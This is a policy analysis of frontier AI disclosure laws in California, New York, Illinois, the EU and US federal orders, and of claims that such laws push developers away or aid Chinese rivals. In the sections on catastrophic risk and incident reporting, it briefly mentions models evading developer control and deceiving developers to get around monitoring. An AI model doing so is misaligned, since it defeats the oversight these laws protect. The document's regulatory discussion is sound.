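# Would pre-release AI disclosure rules drive developers away or help China?

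## What pre-release disclosure rules require

Pre-release disclosure rules are laws that require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to tell a government or the public about a model's risks, tests and accidents. Developers must do this before outsiders can use the model, or while only the developer is using it. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Union has a broader one, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Critics expect these rules to drive developers elsewhere or help their Chinese competitors. How seriously to take those concerns depends first on what the rules require.

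### Which models the rules cover

The rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it exists, so legislators use the amount of arithmetic that goes into training it as a stand-in. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Policy papers sometimes confuse this total with operations per second, a measure of computer speed that has the same abbreviation. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a hundred trillion trillion, and include the computation a developer later uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify the model.

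A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model meant to cross that threshold. The heavier duties and nearly all the fines apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies may now qualify.

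The laws also cover only catastrophic risks, not bias, privacy or lost jobs. The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

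### Disclosure and approval

A disclosure mandate requires a developer to hand over information but leaves the decision to release with the developer. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report on a new model on or before the day it is released. The law does not require an official to read the report first, impose a waiting period, or give any agency the power to stop the release.

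An approval rule forbids release until a government agrees. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug without the consent of the Food and Drug Administration. No American statute requires such consent for frontier AI models, but the White House has considered the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said that the administration was studying an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June did not include an approval rule.

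A disclosure mandate delays a release only if the required document is not ready when the model is, whereas an approval rule delays it for as long as the government takes to decide.

The table below sets out the main regimes. Its state entries follow the statutory text in AGORA's archived copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

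| Regime | Main duties | Timing | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Model report on or before release day; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
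| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a registration statement and a fee | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration before developing or deploying | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | As in New York | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
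| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | Notice to the Commission; testing; risk reduction; security; incident reports | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| US federal framework | Access for government testers | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies | None | Voluntary; still unpublished in mid-October 2026 |

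### The three state laws

Each state law centres on a "frontier AI framework" that a large frontier developer must write and publish. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in that case, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights (the model's trained parameters) from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides the framework's contents, but it violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

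The report required with each new model is modest. A company below the revenue threshold must give its website address, contact details, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A company can comply by including all this in its system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of material removed and keeps the full text for five years.

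These laws define release as letting a third party use, copy or modify the model, with an exception for outside testers. That wording covers a release to even a handful of chosen customers.

Some duties apply to models that no outsider has seen. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it arranges, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws. In California, developers submit them through the same online portal as incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal.

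The laws require developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. All three list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of those kinds require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody is therefore not, by itself, reportable. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

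New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is deliberately similar to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to match California's more closely. The remaining differences are that New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, lacks whistleblower protections, requires registration, and lets the state office consider further reporting and publication requirements. That last power could make New York's law more demanding without a new vote. Large frontier developers may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its large owners and its contact people, and the Act has no provision for refusing one, so registration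 does not work as a licence. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois has gone furthest, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its annual independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that they be read on its premises and not copied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its reporting duties. It does not test the model, and the developer does not have to wait for it before releasing one.

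These laws require less than the proposals that preceded them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what California gave up after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024: a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, precautions before training began, yearly audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. New York's bill, as its legislature first passed it, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York has since dropped that prohibition. CSIS finds that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Illinois is a partial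 exception because it requires both yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

The remaining costs are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which a company counts as large.

### When the state duties begin

Published summaries disagree about the dates, so they have to be checked against the statutes. SB 53 contains no start date for the companies' duties. GovBuddy's *SB 53*, an entry in a bill-tracking service, says that most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after signature. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, so under that rule it takes effect on January 1, 2026, the date the National Law Review also reports. The text mentions January 1, 2027 several times, but for reports that state bodies owe, which may explain some of the confusion.

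The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 set that date, replacing a clause that would have started the act on the ninetieth day after it became law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives a different date, July 1, 2027.

Illinois's Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection start. The framework and audit requirements start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes. The Act sets no later date for the report on each new model, so that requirement seems to start in 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework whose assessments the report must summarize. The gap matters little in practice because California and New York will already require a framework.

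### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, the notice can be due before training ends and months before release. The developer must also test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

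The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so it is a disclosure mandate with safety duties attached. It is stricter than the state laws because the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Its maximum fines are also much higher. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million under the Act, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

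A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model as it goes on the market. According to a CSIS comparison, the Code sets deadlines for incident reports that vary with severity, and the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws leave out.

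### The federal position

Congress had passed no equivalent when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed federal policy in July. President Trump had instead signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. The order opens by promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It asks agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to attack or defend computer systems, and to use it to determine which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer covered models for government examination.

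The examination can last up to 30 days and takes place before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, not directly before public release. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order also disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. On paper, then, the order is neither a disclosure mandate nor an approval rule.

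How the arrangement works in practice is harder to judge. The agencies had until August 1 to define the covered models and write the framework, but the administration still had not made it public on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title. There is some reason to suspect that developers' cooperation is not entirely voluntary, because on June 12, ten days after the order, the government used export controls, which require no pre-release rule, to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model.

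Under separate agreements with developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, assesses models' capabilities and national security implications before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results.

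Two proposals in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, though it is concerned with civil rights, not catastrophe. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines transparency frameworks and security testing for frontier models.

Federal action could also undo the state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome. In August, KPMG said it was unclear whether the three frontier laws would face a challenge.

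### The two objections

Opponents argue that developers will respond to disclosure rules by moving their staff, training, headquarters or sales to places that have none. They also argue that the rules will slow American and allied developers while Chinese ones press on, and so cost the United States and its allies their lead. Both arguments turn on questions of fact:

- How many developers do the rules cover, and can a company escape them by being based elsewhere?
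- How far do they reach models that only the developer uses?
- How hard is it to move frontier development, and what did companies do after earlier threats to leave?
- Does disclosure delay a release at all, and what does a delay cost against Chinese competitors?
- What rules do Chinese developers already face at home?

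## The case that disclosure rules drive AI development away

The objection that regulation would drive AI developers away is older than the disclosure laws now in force. Companies and investors made it most fully in the summer of 2024, in letters opposing SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. That bill went well beyond disclosure. It would have made developers liable for some of the harm other people did with their models and required them to be able to shut a model down. Much of what the opponents wrote concerns those duties, so the objection's strength against a law that requires only disclosure depends on their other arguments.

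### What the opponents wrote

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, made the fullest version of this argument in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that American technology law usually applies once a product reaches consumers and leaves companies largely free to research and publish before then. SB 1047 would have bound developers even if they never sold their models. A company that dislikes a rule about development can move that work elsewhere, whereas under a product rule it can change the product or stop selling it. Ramaswamy called the risk of losing developers to other states and countries, including China, "particularly acute".

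He also thought developers could easily avoid the burden by leaving California. The bill did not require a developer to have any connection with the state, and courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who opposed the bill, supporters countered that it would bind every company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters.

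In an August 21 letter to Wiener, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). He spent most of the letter, though, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security.

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, organized a letter from more than 140 founders, who wrote that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (quoted in Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento*, 2024). According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, they argued that companies outside California would not face the bill's thresholds, which would give companies in the state a reason to leave.

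The largest companies made the argument in milder terms. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta told Wiener the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and that Google predicted the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI.

The investors' trade association, NVCA (2024), argued that startups have small teams, so the same paperwork takes a larger share of their effort and does more to push them to "relocate to other states or nations". It added that even a slight migration of AI startups could reduce revenue in California, which was running a deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes.

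Anthropic, which is also based in San Francisco and would have faced the same duties as OpenAI, took a different view. On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain, according to Nidumolu's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*.

### Disclosure, liability and shutdown duties

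Most of the complaints concern liability and shutdown. Y Combinator's founders objected to fixed thresholds, vague terms, holding developers responsible for misuse, and a "kill switch" they thought would effectively ban open-source development. Meta's Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and a duty to meet testing standards that did not yet exist, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so its developer cannot easily control what others do with it or switch off their copies.

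The Andreessen Horowitz letter's most direct prediction that developers would leave concerns the kill switch, which the bill required them to build before first training a covered model. Ramaswamy argued that hackers could exploit the switch and that companies would face heavy fines for leaving it out, so developers would probably "choose to develop their products outside of California."

Some complaints did concern disclosure. At that stage the bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how its safeguards might fall short. Ramaswamy argued that company officers would have to judge uncertain risks and could face prosecution for leaving one out. He said their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the documents less informative. He also objected that auditors had no agreed standards to apply and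 that competitors could obtain trade secrets through California's public-records law. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, called the perjury threat a "surefire way" to make developers flee.

A disclosure rule can be a reason to leave if the penalty for an honest misjudgment might be prison. But the legislature dealt with the perjury problem before the final vote, and opposition continued. California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on August 23, concedes that amendments had touched on perjury but still criticizes the bill for its liability rules, its kill switch, its vagueness, and the checks that data centres would have to run on customers. Liability, more than disclosure, seems to have sustained the opposition.

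Some opponents had already accepted a form of pre-release disclosure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to notify the federal government during training and share safety test results before release. NVCA described these duties without complaint and cited them as a reason for California not to add its own. OpenAI wrote that commitments under the order reinforced its existing practices.

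The objection to a law built mainly on disclosure came a year later, when California was considering SB 53. BSA (2025), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the bill could stifle frontier development in California "even as those models continue to be developed elsewhere". Its specific complaints were these:

- Published safety protocols could give attackers a roadmap.
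- The audit profession was too immature for compulsory audits, which would also expose trade secrets.
- The definition of an incident was so broad that a company would have to report an employee's brief, accidental access to model weights, even if nothing came of it.
- The 15-day deadline did not make clear whether the clock started with suspicion or with confirmation.

California's legislature addressed several of these objections before it passed the bill. It dropped the audit requirement, allowed redactions and narrowed the definition of an incident. A California State Assembly analysis lists other concessions, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and no longer requiring companies to publish internal-use risk assessments. The 15-day deadline did not change. The objection to compulsory audits is stronger in Illinois, which has adopted them.

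The AI Alliance (2025), a group of open-source developers and researchers, warned that New York's RAISE Act might cause "a flight of AI developers". It dismissed the transparency requirements as busy work, but its main fear was that the bill would make developers liable for what others did with open models. It wrote in June 2025, when the bill still prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

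### Headquarters, researchers, training runs and sales

"Leaving" can mean at least four different things, and the opponents' letters move between them.

A company can move its headquarters without moving most of its engineers. The Andreessen Horowitz letter cites Tesla's move to Austin and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's to Houston, but the newspaper headline it cites for Hewlett Packard Enterprise attributes the move to saving money and recruiting talent, not technology regulation. A company can also change where it is legally incorporated, which is even less disruptive. In a letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that OpenAI later quoted, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

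OpenAI and Y Combinator predicted a loss of researchers, which is the most serious loss for a state because researchers pay income tax, start new companies and attract other researchers. A company can cause this loss without relocating anyone, by doing its future hiring elsewhere.

BSA's warning is about losing training runs, which take place in data centres that may be far from the people who design the models. If a California law applied only to training done in the state, a company could move its training elsewhere and keep its staff in San Francisco. The law would then have little effect, though the state would also lose little.

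Sales are different because withdrawing a product hurts customers in the place that made the rule. The Andreessen Horowitz letter notes that Apple and Meta had recently said they would hold back AI products in the European Union, and Lofgren also cites Meta's decision. These partial exits are better evidence that companies might withhold products than that researchers might leave. Apple's delay arose from the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms. In New York, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute (2025) predicted the same behaviour: "Companies may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here".

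### When leaving pays

A company gains by leaving only if the cost of compliance it escapes is greater than the cost of moving plus the income it gives up:

*compliance cost escaped > cost of moving + income given up*

All three amounts must cover the same period. Income here means profit, because a company that stops selling somewhere also stops paying to serve customers there. The compliance cost excludes testing and reporting that the company would have done anyway.

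If a disclosure rule applies only to companies located in a state, a company can avoid it by moving its operations and still sell to the state's residents. If the rule applies to anyone who sells in the state, moving doesn't help the company avoid it, and the company would have to give up its customers there.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose complying with a disclosure rule costs a developer $10 million a year, moving its operations would cost $200 million, and it earns $100 million a year in profit from the state's customers. Suppose a stricter law would add a 5 percent chance each year of a $1 billion court judgment, an expected cost of $50 million a year. The last row replaces the state with a small market worth $8 million a year in profit.

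| Rule (over five years) | Cost escaped | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to location, disclosure only | $50 million | $200 million | Stay |
| Tied to location, disclosure and liability | $300 million | $200 million | Leave |
| Tied to sales, disclosure only | $50 million | $500 million | Stay |
| Tied to sales, disclosure and liability | $300 million | $500 million | Stay |
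| Tied to sales, disclosure only, small market | $50 million | $40 million | Leave |

On these numbers, a location rule would drive the company out only if compliance cost more than $40 million a year. For a sales rule in the large market, the threshold is $100 million. Adding liability changes the result for the location rule, which fits the emphasis of the 2024 letters. A law covering both location and sales would be even harder to escape, since the company would have to move and give up its customers, at a cost of $700 million.

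A location-based rule can give small companies more reason to move. If a ten-person startup would spend $200,000 a year on compliance and could move for $500,000, moving would save it $500,000 over five years. This example illustrates NVCA's argument. Its strength depends on which companies the law covers, and the revenue threshold in the three state laws exempts startups from the heavier duties.

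The calculation can understate the risk because a company choosing where to put its next office has nothing to move, so a small difference in regulation can matter. Apple, one of the Andreessen Horowitz examples, stayed in California but built a $1 billion campus in North Carolina. Building elsewhere avoids a rule only if the rule covers particular sites. A duty to publish one safety framework for the whole company applies as long as any covered part of the business remains.

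Another argument is that companies plan for the laws they expect. Ramaswamy pointed out that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer training at a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months. A company that also expects new duties to follow, as New York's law allows, might reasonably plan for higher compliance costs than today's rules impose.

### The Encina forecast

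*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a forecast by the consulting firm Encina Advisors (2024), concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state because of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition against the bill, hosts the study on one of its websites and publicized it in a news release, *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024). The study does not name a client, and the release does not mention who paid for it.

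Encina's six-page paper does not estimate how many companies would leave. It contains no survey of companies, no estimate of compliance costs and no comparison with what happened after earlier laws. It describes the size of the industry and argues that the bill would make the industry's future uncertain. Its evidence about startups is an interview in which Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill, questioned how the $100 million cost threshold would work. For established companies, Encina cited research showing that attackers can get past a model's safeguards, and inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. The later disclosure laws do not require developers to vouch for a model's safety.

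The numbers therefore measure what California had, not what it would lose:

- **Companies:** 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a *Forbes* list were in California.
- **Investment:** Bay Area AI startups raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the global total.
- **Jobs:** One industry category employed 111,259 people in California, who earned $24.0 billion in wages and paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

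The study comes closest to estimating a fiscal cost with its jobs figure, which is much too broad. The figure covers research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it includes laboratories that have nothing to do with AI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The tax estimate assumes that every worker files as a single person. If a tenth of those workers left, the state would lose about $186 million a year in tax revenue on Encina's assumptions, but the study gives no reason to choose a tenth over a hundredth or a half.

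The Encina study also contains mistakes. It reported that capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is 132 percent, and the Chamber's release repeated the error. Encina also put the Bay Area's share of American AI job postings at 59 percent and California's at 15.31 percent, although California includes the Bay Area. The figures come from different data companies that evidently counted different things, and Encina did not reconcile them.

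The timing weakens the forecast further. Encina dated the study August 12, but the Chamber publicized it on August 21, when Amodei was already commenting on an amended bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the forecast was never directly tested. Encina also thought that companies would find other American states more attractive than foreign countries, because those states have established technology centres and moving overseas would cost more. This implies that most of what California lost would go to other states.

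California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives the legislature nonpartisan budget advice, was more cautious about the effects of a much stricter proposal. In *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the office examined a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission with power to delay increases in AI capability and fine companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue. It wrote that companies could change their research or investment decisions in response, affecting tax revenue, but that whether this would happen "is uncertain".

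Business groups still make the broader argument. *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026), a brief for the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California. It lists regulatory uncertainty and competition from other states among the threats to that position.

### Supporters of regulation and the small-market problem

People who favour regulating frontier AI also worry that it could drive developers away. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed safety standards for frontier models and, for the riskiest, a possible licensing system. They warned that such rules could backfire if companies moved to places with looser ones. They suggested applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. Few people would emigrate to use a different model, and companies would still want their business. This would replace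 the location rule in the calculation above with a sales rule.

Disclosure rules are less likely to drive developers out of a large market. California, the world's fifth-largest economy according to *Setting the Record Straight*, is expensive to abandon. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) argue for a British regulator of frontier AI, but they acknowledge that the United Kingdom has less to offer companies, some of which might leave rather than comply if it demanded things they did not already do. They also think the EU is more likely than Britain to set rules that companies follow worldwide.

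Britain could lose more if companies stopped selling their models there than if developers moved away. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of the economic gains from AI to come from using it, so losing access to the best models would hurt the economy even if Google DeepMind stayed in London. They propose keeping the extra cost of British rules low by building on companies' existing practices and international commitments. In the table's small-market case, a company that had already done most of the work for other governments might spend only an extra $1 million a year to comply in Britain. Leaving would save it $5 million over five years but lose it $40 million in profit, so it would stay.

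## The case that disclosure rules help Chinese developers

Even if disclosure rules drove no company away, they could slow the companies they cover, while Chinese developers would not have to slow down. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and some investors and free-market policy analysts hold some version of this view. Its most influential advocate is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and still advises Trump. In June he warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

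### The order Trump withdrew in May 2026

The argument has changed federal policy at least once. On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Axios reported the same day, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that Trump said the country was leading China and he did not want "to get in the way of that lead".

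Participation under the draft order was voluntary, and the text ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support and that Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose it. Sacks then called Trump on the morning of the signing. Citing Politico, Kahn writes that Sacks feared the review would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

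Other executives' part in the decision is disputed. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House not to go ahead with the order, and found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. But Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Competition with China may not have been the only reason for the decision. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation".

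Twelve days later, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the leaked draft, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The most important change cut the review period to 30 days. Sacks called this a "game changer" because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases". In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he also said that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not routine updates.

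### Why a few months might matter

People who worry about the American lead in AI think a three-month delay could matter more than it would in most industries, where a company loses about three months of sales, because whoever is ahead in AI at the right moment may stay ahead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, expect the next three years to be decisive. They acknowledge that a reasonable person could give more weight to "the compounding cost of slowing American AI development" than to the security benefits of review.

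Part of the case is commercial. Customers who build their software around one company's model may stay with that company, and their payments help it buy computing power for its next model. This first-mover advantage exists only if early customers are hard to win back. That is hard to reconcile with another common fear among critics of regulation, that customers will quickly switch to Chinese models.

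The other part concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If better models help a company build its next model faster, a small head start might grow. But for a short lead to become a commanding one, the rate of improvement must keep rising. If two countries' models improve at the same steady percentage rate, the leader stays the same number of months ahead and keeps the same proportional advantage, so a three-month delay sets a country back only three months.

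The table below illustrates this by showing the rival's capability as a share of the leader's. It uses an invented curve on which capability is inversely proportional to the time left before capability would become infinite.

| Time left for the leader | Rival six months behind | Rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 80% | 89% |
| 6 months | 50% | 67% |
| 1 month | 14% | 25% |

On this curve, a delay that halves a six-month lead barely matters at first, but by the last month it leaves the leader four times as capable as its rival instead of seven times. So people who expect growth like this have reason to care about delays of a few months.

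But a developer can use a finished model in its own research before releasing it, so the research argument applies mainly to rules that slow training or restrict internal use. A release delay affects research only indirectly, for example by postponing the income that pays for computing power.

People who hold this view also disagree about how fragile the US lead is. Sacks measures it in months, but Trump said on September 29 that "we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). If Trump is right, the country can accept more delay than Sacks allows and still keep its lead.

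### Delayed releases

A rule delays a release only if a finished model has to wait for it. A 90-day government review could cause such a delay, and Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a company taking part "ships later than one that doesn't". They also question whether CAISI has the staff to keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If reviewers fell behind, a 90-day limit might become the usual wait, or developers might have to release unreviewed models.

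A review could also hold back American models abroad. One industry source asked Axios whether a company that gave the government a model for 90 days could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

These worries are reasonable for a long review, but they do not easily apply to the state laws, which impose no waiting period. Sacks argues that a 30-day government examination need not delay a model. If so, a document due at launch should not delay one either.

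### Researchers' time and training schedules

Paperwork could slow a company without delaying any particular release, but only if the people preparing the reports would otherwise be improving models and the reports go beyond what the company would have written anyway.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, made a broader version of the argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025. His *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) says that a training run can last several months and that developers cannot afford 50 of them, one for each state. A state rule that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model that people in other states get. He contrasts this with a California law on how farmers raise pigs, which the Supreme Court let stand in 2023. Pork producers did not have to change their product, he argues, because "a pig is a pig". Contradictory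 laws in California, Colorado and New York could force developers to alter their training schedules, and he thinks the whole country would be worse off.

This is a plausible objection to conflicting rules about how to train a model. It is weaker against disclosure rules, because a company can describe one model to several governments without training it several times. The three frontier laws also require much the same documents. Frazier's evidence on training schedules is OpenAI's forecast of what a patchwork of state laws might do, and he does not estimate how much time a developer would lose. He testified eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53.

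### Review that hardens into approval

Many opponents fear a disclosure rule itself less than what it could become. A government that receives models or reports before release might begin to demand changes, and companies that depend on its goodwill might find it hard to refuse.

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that Chinese regulators turned a registration requirement into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model's safety and politics satisfied them. He warns that an American administration with a similar checkpoint might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and end by asking why a model disagreed with federal policy. His example is a better warning about political control than about competitiveness, because Chinese developers work under that system and Sacks still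 puts them less than a year behind.

Events in the United States gave opponents stronger evidence. Within four weeks of signing the voluntary order in June, the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web (2026) reports that this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. One executive told Politico the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime". OpenAI accepted the restriction but said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis company RANE.

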